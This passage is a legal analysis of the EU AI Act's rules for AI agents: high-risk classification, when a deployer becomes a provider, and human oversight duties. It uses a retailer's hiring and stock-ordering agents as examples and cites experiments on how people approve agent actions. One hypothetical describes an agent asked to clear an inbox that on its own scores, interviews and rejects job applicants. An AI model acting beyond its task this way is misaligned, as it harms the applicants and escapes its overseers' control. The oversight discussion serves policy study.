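- **The use route:** the provider means the system for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and the administration of justice.

The list includes recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Nannini and colleagues put agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails in the same category.

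Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's own instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. This gives the provider a good deal of control over its own duties. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category by saying its agent is meant for something else. If so, avoiding the category would be easy for the provider of an agent that can do almost any office task.

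The European Commission tried to close this gap in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful, without consistently limiting it or excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid using the system for recruitment do not help if the provider's examples or advertising promote that use. The provider itself assesses whether its system is high-risk, and national authorities supervise the assessment.

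Gardhouse and colleagues' summary is slightly stricter than the draft itself. They say general-purpose systems are high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses, whereas the draft's wording starts from how the provider presents the system. A vendor that advertises a "stock-ordering agent for shops" and never mentions recruitment therefore has a better case under the draft than under their summary that its agent is not high-risk.

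A vendor could challenge the Commission's draft because it treats some foreseeable uses as intended, which blurs a distinction in the Act. The Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is by definition outside the intended purpose. But a court would probably accept that a vendor advertising an agent for "anything your office needs" has itself described hiring as one of its uses. The vendor's challenge would be stronger if its advertising were narrow and an authority relied only on what the agent was able to do.

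Having a person make the final decision does not normally change the classification. The recruitment entry in Annex III covers systems meant to filter applications or evaluate candidates, whoever makes the choice afterwards. Under the Commission's guidelines on the definition, a proposed hire is a recommendation if a manager will review it and a decision if the system applies it automatically, and both are outputs of an AI system. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. It never exempts a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants on their personal qualities would usually do that.

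A vendor might also try dividing the work, with one agent reading CVs, a second scoring them and a third sending rejections. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper presenting a safety test for agents, reports that the draft guidance treats AI systems linked through their actions in one use as a single high-risk system. On that reading, the vendor gains nothing by splitting the tool. *Boiling the Frog* also argues that this could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk category, which seems to go too far. The Act regulates models under a separate chapter, and the lab's model does not become a high-risk system because somebody else built a hiring tool on it.

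The May draft is not binding, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### The retailer's agent in two jobs

Suppose first that the vendor sells the agent as a hiring assistant that ranks applicants. It is an AI system, and it is high-risk because recruitment is a listed use. Before selling it, the vendor will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible.

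If the vendor instead sells the agent to order stock, and all the vendor's materials describe only that use, the agent is still an AI system but probably not a high-risk one, because Annex III does not list buying goods for a shop. The Act's bans, for example on harmful manipulation, still apply. If the agent emails people at the suppliers, the transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 also apply, and those people should be told that they are dealing with AI. But the Act does not require the vendor to cap the size of an order or test whether the agent confuses 100 with 10,000. The retailer has to rely on its contract for those protections.

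A vendor that advertises one agent for every office task is in a more difficult position, because under the May draft the agent's intended purpose includes hiring. That makes the agent high-risk even at a retailer that only uses it to order stock. The vendor would have a good reason to sell two narrower agents. If the retailer then used the ordering agent to rank CVs, the retailer could take on the provider's duties.

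The warehouse accident falls under the product route, if it falls under either. Software that stops a robot before it hits someone could well be a safety component. An agent that only chooses which shelf the robot visits probably isn't one, even though its wrong instruction led to the visitor's injury.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later for the product route. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because of delays in writing standards. The European Parliament's research service records that the standard on quality management came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

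The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The May draft gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026, when the rules were originally due to apply to recruitment tools. A vendor that relies on this exemption has a reason to avoid redesigning an old hiring agent, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

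An applicant whom the agent rejects in December 2026 therefore cannot complain that the vendor neglected its duties for high-risk systems. She can still rely on discrimination law and on EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

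## When does a company that uses an AI system become its provider?

If the retailer used its stock-ordering agent to rank CVs, it could take on the duties of the company that made the agent, even if it wrote no code and sold nothing. The AI Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider, which has heavier duties, because of how it changes or uses a system.

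### What each role requires

A provider develops or commissions a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a retailer whose IT staff build a hiring tool for its own shops is both provider and deployer.

For high-risk systems the two roles differ a great deal:

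| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the quality of the data, tests accuracy and security, and makes logging and human oversight possible | Assigns competent people to oversee the system |
| Approval | Carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database | Nothing, unless it is a public authority, which must register its use |
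| Records | Writes technical documents and instructions, keeps them for ten years, and runs a quality management system | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| During use | Monitors how the system performs, and corrects or recalls it if necessary | Follows the instructions and makes sure that the data it feeds in suits the purpose |
| After a serious incident | Reports it to the authorities | Informs the provider and the authorities |
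| People affected | Gives deployers enough information to understand the outputs | Tells workers and job applicants that it is using the system |

A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the provider does this itself, without an outside inspector. This would still be difficult for a shop that became the provider, because it would have to document how the system was trained and tested, and only the vendor or the AI lab is likely to have that information. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is the same for providers and for companies that only use a system: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. Being classed as a provider therefore matters mainly because providers have many more duties.

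Article 25 is in the same part of the Act as these duties, so under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) it also starts to apply to hiring tools in December 2027. A retailer that signs a three-year contract for a hiring agent now will still be using the agent then.

### Three ways to take over the role

The simplest way for a company to become the provider is to put its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, which gives it the provider's duties. If the retailer licensed the vendor's hiring assistant, renamed it and offered it to its franchise shops, it would become the provider without changing the software. Article 25 does not specify how prominent the name has to be. Many employers run a vendor's hiring software behind a careers page with their own logo. They could argue that the logo is on the page and not on the system, which seems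 right, but the wording does not settle it.

A company also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk.

The last way a company can become the provider is by changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission notes in its May draft that this includes general-purpose systems, such as chat assistants. Ordinary businesses are probably most likely to become providers this way, since it requires no technical change.

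When a company puts its own brand on a system, the Act lets it and the vendor allocate the duties differently in a contract. The Act has no such wording for a company that modifies a system or changes its purpose. If the vendor promised to handle compliance and the retailer then rebuilt the hiring agent, an authority could still treat the retailer as the provider, though the retailer might have a claim against the vendor.

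The retailer's warehouse robot comes under different rules because the European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. They also required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into EU machinery law by August 2028. A change to the robot's software has to be judged under machinery law's own test of substantial modification, which applies from January 2027.

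### The first assessment as the baseline

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system is on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The same change can therefore be routine for one product and substantial for another. Suppose one vendor assesses its hiring tool only for entry-level shop jobs. A competitor assesses a similar tool for every job in retail, includes monthly retraining in the assessment, and sets a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. The competitor has to do more testing before selling its tool, but its customers can change much more without becoming providers. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Daniel Schnurr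 (2026) calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice because it decides in advance who along the value chain will have to pay for reassessment. Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its release are not a substantial modification if the provider settled them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For instance, a hiring tool could learn from which applicants managers chose to interview, but it has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. If it learned to reject most applicants over 50, the vendor could not rely on having written that "the system may learn". Matthias argued that no manual can list everything a learning machine will do. The Act instead requires a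 set of limits on how far the machine's performance may move, which is more achievable.

After a substantial modification, the law treats the AI system as a new one that needs a new conformity assessment, even if the company that modified it keeps using it only internally. But the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, says the company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

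It is less clear whether an improvement can be a substantial modification. The Blue Guide's test is whether a change created a new hazard or increased the risk, and the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, applies a similar test to software updates. But Article 3(23) only requires that compliance "is affected". Read literally, that could include an update that made a hiring tool fairer, and a vendor might then delay the update to avoid the paperwork. The Act's preamble links its test to the older product rules, which is a good reason to follow the Blue Guide and look for added risk.

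The baseline works badly when one system relies on another. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how sensitive its alarms are on the ward afterwards. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate. The ward system may now miss patients who are getting worse, because a given score no longer indicates the same risk as it did when the ward system's vendor tested it. Yet nobody has substantially modified any of the systems, at least when each is considered separately. An office with several linked agents could have the same problem.

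Many small updates can also take a system far from its first assessment, even if no single update is substantial. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether such updates add up to a substantial modification, although he otherwise wants routine changes left alone. CERRE's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and light regulation of updates would suit companies like these. Still, he makes a fair point that companies will update less if they have to redo their compliance work after every update.

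Systems that are exempt because they were on the market before the cut-off date may never have had a first assessment. The European Parliament and Council made clear that one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. To decide whether the design had since changed significantly, an authority would have to compare the new design with the old one, perhaps with very little paperwork.

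### Hiring tools that change

Schnurr applies these rules to a retailer that buys a high-risk system to screen job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. If the vendor did not anticipate all these changes in its assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The Act lists promotion as a separate use, the data is of a new kind, and the video feature adds new ways for the system to fail.

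A company also clearly becomes a provider when it builds a CV ranker on a general system. In Schnurr's example, the company uses a prompt template it has written to send a job description and a batch of CVs to a general-purpose chat system, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Article 25 applies because the company has given a high-risk purpose to a chat system that was not high-risk. One could reach the same result without Article 25, since the company has developed an AI system and put it into service under its own name.

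Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- **More jobs.** The retailer uses the unchanged system for every vacancy, including accountants and managers. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and the vendor assessed the system for entry-level jobs. This suggests that the purpose has changed. But Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and nobody has touched the software. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another is probably substantial, but considers it unclear how far a company can expand within a single use.
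- **Retraining.** HR retrains the model periodically on the last twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this and set limits, the retailer is probably safe. Otherwise the answer depends on whether the shift affects compliance, and the retailer can only find that out by testing the system before and after each round.
- **Scoring weights.** HR changes how much each criterion counts and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor supplied. The retailer has a strong argument that the vendor foresaw this, because the vendor built the settings page. But a vendor can foresee that customers will move a slider without having tested every position of it. The vendor could remove most of the doubt by letting customers choose only from the range it has tested.
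- **A new model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and the accuracy of its predictions changes significantly. This may well be a substantial modification, but it does not make the retailer a provider, because the vendor made the change. What is uncertain is whether the vendor has to assess the system again.

### An assistant that HR staff use on CVs

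A company might license a general assistant for all its employees. Its HR staff screen and rank job candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. There are three reasons for doubt.

The answer depends partly on what the assistant contributes to the decision. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission's test for hiring tools is whether they "materially influence" a decision about a person. Tools that score, filter or rank candidates usually do, while those that only put CV data into a standard format, find duplicates or plan interviews may not. A summary of a candidate falls between these two groups, and a comparison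 table is close to a ranking. Even if the tool ranks nobody, a summary that leaves out the reason for a career gap could prevent a candidate from getting an interview.

It is also doubtful whether anyone has modified the assistant's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider says in its materials, and an HR employee who pastes in a CV does not change those materials. On a narrow reading, the company becomes a provider only if it does something that resembles a provider's work, such as writing a standard prompt or ordering HR to screen applicants with the assistant. On a wide reading, regular use that managers know about would be enough. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. But a high threshold would reward an employer for leaving the matter to its staff and never asking what they did. The employer should probably count as a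 provider if it instructs staff to use the assistant this way, or knows that they rely on it and lets them continue.

The assistant may already have been high-risk before the company used it on CVs. The May draft suggests it would be if the vendor marketed it for almost any purpose. In that case, the company did not make it high-risk by changing its purpose, so the vendor is the provider and the company remains a deployer. DLA Piper starts from the view that the user of a multi-purpose tool chooses its purpose and so may take on the provider's duties, but it concedes that the draft complicates this. The company's role could therefore depend on vendor advertising that it may never have read.

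### What the first provider still owes

When a company takes over as provider, the vendor stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but remains the provider of the copies its other customers use. Under Article 25(2), the vendor must cooperate closely with the new provider, supply the necessary information, and give the technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect.

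The European Parliament and Council made this duty more specific in the text they signed on 8 July 2026. Where relevant, the vendor must now provide:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The amending regulation, number 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a notice from the transport technology partnership ERTICO.

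For a retailer that has modified its hiring tool, the list of known failures may be the most useful item, since the retailer could otherwise spend months rejecting applicants before it discovers them. But Schnurr points out that the Act does not seem to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change. A vendor with thousands of customers may first learn of its duty when one of them asks for the documents. The Act also does not settle how much a vendor can withhold as a trade secret.

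The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", because Article 25(2) then does not apply. Suppose the vendor of the stock-ordering agent puts this in its instructions and contract, and the retailer uses the agent to rank CVs anyway. The retailer then has all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to meet them. It would probably have to stop using the agent for hiring, which may be what the legislators wanted.

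By its wording, the prohibition covers only a system that becomes high-risk, so the vendor of a hiring tool that was high-risk from the start cannot use it to refuse help to a customer that substantially modifies the tool. It also does not help a vendor whose advertising shows the agent sorting applicants, because that agent is already high-risk under the May draft. Schnurr asks whether a vendor should also need technical barriers to back up its prohibition, a question the Act leaves open.

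The exception is also poorly drafted. It provides that "this paragraph" does not apply, but the same paragraph contains the rule that the vendor stops being the provider. On a literal reading, a vendor that prohibited high-risk use would remain a provider alongside the retailer. A court would probably reject that reading, because the rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents.

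A separate rule, Article 25(4), requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what help they will give. This rule has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a vendor that avoids the first duty by prohibiting such use could still have this one. The question affects the CV ranker built on a general chat system, because the chat system could count as either a system whose purpose has changed or a component of a new system.

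### Retraining the model and adding tools

A company that changes the general-purpose model itself, and not only the system around it, can become a model provider. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these models, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

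If a lab used 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model, a vendor would reach the threshold by using 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train it further. Teaching a model to read one retailer's purchase orders takes a tiny fraction of that. If the vendor cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. A vendor that reaches the threshold has a model provider's duties only for its modification, such as documenting the data it added.

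The Act's preamble also exempts some companies that modify a model only for internal use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or uses that affect people's rights. Schnurr notes that these conditions are vague. A retailer that used its own modified model to choose between job applicants would almost certainly not qualify, because that use affects the applicants' rights.

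Connecting a model to tools uses no training compute, so by this measure it never makes anyone a model provider. This holds even though the one-third figure is only an indication, because the guidelines are about changes to the model. Giving an agent access to a bank account lets it do things it could not do before, but the model inside it stays the same. The result is still a little odd, because the Commission considers a model's use of tools when it decides whether the lab's model poses systemic risk.

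The company may still be responsible for the tools under the rules for systems. Schnurr's list of changes that could count as a substantial modification includes external tools, new data sources, the program that runs an agent, standing instructions that unlock new abilities, looser safety filters, and weaker human oversight. If the vendor had assessed a hiring agent only for drafting rejections, and the retailer let it send them by itself, the retailer could well become the provider.

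This applies only to systems that are already high-risk. For other systems, the test in Article 25 depends on the system's purpose, not its powers. Suppose the retailer gave its stock-ordering agent access to the company bank account, removed the £200 limit on each order and moved the supervising employee to another job. The agent could then order 10,000 units instead of 100, which would make it far more dangerous to the retailer and its suppliers. But it would still be a stock-ordering agent, so nobody's role under the Act would change, and the retailer would remain the deployer of a system that is not high-risk.

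### An agent that starts hiring by itself

In all these cases, a person decided something. Suppose instead that the vendor sells an agent for email and purchasing, and a shop manager tells it to clear the backlog in a shared inbox. The inbox contains 60 job applications. The agent works out what the shop needs, scores the applicants, invites five to interview and rejects the rest, though neither company meant it to do any hiring.

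Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases, because it assumes that somebody deliberately gave the system its purpose. He leaves open whether the vendor or the organisation using the agent should be responsible.

There is a good case for holding the vendor responsible. It gave the agent the ability to plan and use tools, and anyone who sells an agent that can read a company's email should expect it to encounter job applications. The vendor could protect every customer by making the agent stop and ask before it evaluates a person. If it advertised the agent for general office work, the May draft would probably make it the provider of a high-risk system anyway. But the vendor may be unable to see what the agent does in a customer's inbox. A rule that made vendors responsible for anything an agent might do would also put almost every general agent in the high-risk category, including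 those that never process a CV.

The argument for treating the retailer as the provider is that it controlled the setting. It connected the inbox, chose the permissions, wrote the instruction and benefited from the work. It could also have read the agent's sent messages that afternoon, which the vendor could not. But it is a stretch to say that the retailer "modified the intended purpose" of the agent by telling it to clear a backlog. Treating the retailer as the provider would also create a duty that nobody could perform, because a provider has to complete the conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into service, and the retailer would have broken that rule before it knew that the law applied.

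The Commission's drafts suggest a third answer, that the agent was never high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the "only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. The draft treats agents that act together as one system, but only if their combined actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. So if the vendor described its agent narrowly and consistently, the agent rejected 55 people and no company was the provider or deployer of a high-risk system. DLA Piper reads the draft's test for hiring tools as depending on the effect on individuals, not on a system's stated purpose. That reading would protect applicants better, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "only relevant determinant".

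Article 25, as now worded, is probably best read as making the retailer a provider only after it learns that the agent has been rejecting applicants. Before then, nobody at the retailer has chosen a purpose, so Article 25 has nothing to apply to. If a manager discovers the rejections and lets the agent handle next month's applications too, the retailer has chosen to use it for hiring and should count as its provider. The weakness of this approach is that it favours a retailer that never checks what its agent is doing. Regulators could address this by asking what the retailer ought to have noticed, as courts do in negligence cases, but Article 25 does not mention that test.

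The European Commission could resolve some of this without new legislation. In its May draft, it promised separate guidelines on Article 25, explaining in more detail when a company becomes a provider. It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, a year before the duties for hiring tools begin.

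## What must the person supervising an AI agent do?

Suppose the vendor sold its agent as a hiring assistant, the agent drafted the applicant's rejection, and an employee in the retailer's HR department clicked "approve". The system is still high-risk under the AI Act, even though a person approved the rejection. Her approval does not make her responsible under the Act either, because the Act describes the overseer's job but gives the duties to the two companies. From December 2027, the vendor will have to build a hiring system that people can oversee, and the retailer will have to assign suitable people to oversee it.

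### What the vendor and the retailer owe

Article 14 sets out the provider's duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The vendor can build oversight measures into the product, for instance by showing each CV next to the agent's score. It can also specify measures for the retailer to carry out, such as having a second reader for borderline candidates. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

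The vendor must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

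Each item applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, whereas one person is enough for a job application. The two-person rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires the retailer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. An HR assistant who needs her manager's consent to reinstate a candidate probably lacks the authority. Support should include enough time to read the applications, though the Act doesn't say so. If the retailer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform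 the vendor and the authorities.

Responsibility for automation bias is divided less clearly between vendor and retailer. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division asymmetric. The vendor has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, while Article 26 doesn't mention it. A vendor might try to meet its duty with a warning in a training video. But the retailer decides how many applications each person has to check, and that workload may affect over-reliance more than any warning.

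Neither article imposes a duty on the employee. She runs the hiring assistant under the retailer's authority, so the retailer is the deployer. A shopkeeper who uses an agent to hire staff and checks its work herself would be both deployer and overseer, so she would have the duties.

### What the employee risks herself

The AI Act does not protect an overseer from other laws. Her employer could discipline or dismiss her for ignoring an instruction to read every application. It might also try to recover from her what it had paid the applicant. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court held that a lorry driver had to reimburse his employer after he carelessly injured a workmate. Such claims are rare because British insurers later agreed not to bring them unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

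Article 2(11) of the amended Act lets EU countries keep or pass laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI (marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

Discrimination law can also make individuals liable. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employee who discriminates against an applicant in the course of her work can be liable alongside her employer. Approving an agent's biased recommendation in good faith is much less certain to count as discrimination.

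Members of regulated professions risk more because they also answer to a regulator. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted diagnosis can expect the medical regulator to treat it as the doctor's own.

Criminal law matters mostly where someone could get hurt. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes it an offence for employees not to take reasonable care for the safety of people affected by their work. An overseer who saw the warehouse robot heading for the visitor and did nothing could face prosecution. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an overseer who takes the blame for a system she had little control over, and how much control she has depends largely on the vendor.

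### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what they leave for the user to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if it has to consult someone before each action. The table applies the paper's five user roles, from least to most agent autonomy, to the hiring assistant.

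| The employee's role | How the hiring assistant works | What she can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She runs the recruitment and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of a CV | Almost any action, because the agent does nothing until she asks or agrees |
| Collaborator | She and the agent plan together and divide the applications between them | Any mistake she notices in time, because she can edit its work or take over |
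| Consultant | The agent runs the recruitment and asks for her views along the way | Mistakes she notices when it consults her; she can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs a decision signed off | Only what it submits to her |
| Observer | The agent sends the rejections, and she can read a log | Only what it has not done yet, by switching it off completely |

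The employee in the example is an approver. The retailer's policy might describe her as the person who "makes the final decision", but if the product shows her only a score and a button, she cannot compare candidates or change the criteria, however well she is trained. The retailer could have bought a different product or told her to read all the CVs first, though reading them all would remove much of the reason for buying an agent.

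Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver role for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. In hiring, a wrongly rejected applicant loses a job, while a retailer with 60 other candidates may lose almost nothing. If the vendor and the retailer consider only their own losses, they will see rejections as low-stakes and choose the approver role.

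An observer-level hiring assistant would have trouble meeting Article 14, since the employee could stop it but could not override an individual rejection before it was sent. An approver-level one can satisfy every item on the list. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve requests without reviewing them, and that agents will fail to recognise which actions need approval. They also note that an agent that needs a simple approval for a risky action poses a similar risk to one that needs no approval. The two designs may therefore differ much more in law than in practice.

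Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The vendor would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting. Certificates would help a court establish how much control the vendor had left to the user. In the proposed test, an evaluator first runs the agent alone, then lets a user help more and more until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The test is less useful to a court because it measures how much help the agent needs, not whether the user understood what she approved or could have prevented any harm.

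### How well people supervise

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on people who approve an AI agent's actions. In it, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

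An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding human approval would have raised the total only to 943, because people refused just six commands that the check would have let through. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the check would still have missed 11%.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default for many customers, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, so they may have read less carefully than someone guarding her own company's database would.

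Data from real customers suggests that this would not be enough. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting a task. People seem to engage more with a plan than with repeated requests to run commands, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

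Experienced users more often let an AI agent work without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

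Anthropic's explanation is plausible for programming, but experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, while an HR employee cannot find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

*BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with the help of an AI that favoured some racial groups. They followed the AI's preferences up to 90% of the time, whereas people without the AI chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. People using the AI therefore often reproduced the kind of error an overseer is supposed to catch.

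Neither a better AI system nor a more experienced supervisor guarantees better supervision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research that found recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel" when they had AI help. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. Experience had a different effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis in pathology, where participants who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI. This protected them from its mistakes, but the paper warns that such people may also ignore good advice.

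Time pressure made participants in the pathology experiment rely more on the AI's suggestions. Recruiters face the same pressure when a vacancy attracts many applicants. In one of the two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters could study every application in detail. In the other, thousands of people applied, so recruiters had to use shortcuts to filter them. Those who saw the results of an AI-run interview could concentrate on the candidates who had passed it. A recruiter who works this way may never read the application of someone the AI wrongly failed.

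More human intervention is not always better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues of hiring at 15 service companies. Managers who seemed to make more exceptions to the results of a job test made worse hires on average. The review itself concludes that having a person in the process is weak evidence of safety unless she has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Article 26 expressly requires only authority, though the Act's references to support and to interpreting outputs arguably cover time and information.

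The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that automation bias also appears to vary with accountability. Making overseers personally liable might therefore make some of them more careful. But it would not give them more time or better information, and the company that controls both would have less reason to provide them.

### Does Article 14 suit agents that run unattended?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 fits AI agents poorly because it assumes that a person can follow what a system is doing in real time and can stop or reverse it. An agent may act too quickly to follow, or may hand parts of its work to other agents, and nobody fully understands how it reaches its decisions. Someone has to specify in advance what should trigger an automatic emergency switch, which is difficult when the agent meets new situations. Some actions can't be reversed because there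 is no safe earlier state to return to. Close supervision also costs money and removes much of the benefit of an agent that works alone.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find the division of labour inadequate. The vendor must design oversight measures, but may not get enough information from the AI lab to explain how the model behaves. The retailer is closest to what the agent does and must appoint competent people and monitor the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues say it does not have to put the vendor's oversight measures into practice.

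This last criticism seems too strong. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and it leaves them free to organise "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider" in their own way. If the instructions called for a second reader, a retailer could hardly argue that this freedom allowed it to have none. The criticism is stronger if the vendor's instructions are vague, because the retailer then has little to follow.

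The main reply to Gardhouse and colleagues is that oversight does not have to mean approving each step. Article 14 requires measures that match the system's autonomy, but it does not require a person to confirm every action of a hiring agent. Anthropic argues that an overseer needs to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes some alternatives. A user can let an agent read a calendar freely, require approval before it sends an invitation, and block other actions. She can also review and edit the agent's whole plan before it starts. Anthropic admits it is still working out how people can follow an agent that delegates work to several others.

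Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from rules that let them run for longer without interruption. But organisations that don't sell agents have proposed something similar. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* recommends confining powerful agents to actions approved in advance. It would still require human approval for actions that could endanger life, move large sums of money or alter critical infrastructure.

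Such limits would have worked well for the retailer's stock. A £200 cap on each order stops a purchase of 10,000 units even if the supervising employee is away. Limits work less well for hiring, because a rejection email moves no money, endangers nobody's life, and looks the same whether it is fair or unfair. The unfairness may become visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions and finds, for instance, that the agent rejects nearly everyone over 50.

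The person supervising a hiring agent should therefore use its logs to check the rejection rates for different groups regularly. The retailer could also have someone judge a random sample of applications without seeing the agent's scores, then compare the results. Holding all rejection emails until the next morning would also help, because an email can be deleted while it is still in the queue. Anthropic's February study counted emailing a customer as an irreversible action, and sending a rejection email is much the same.

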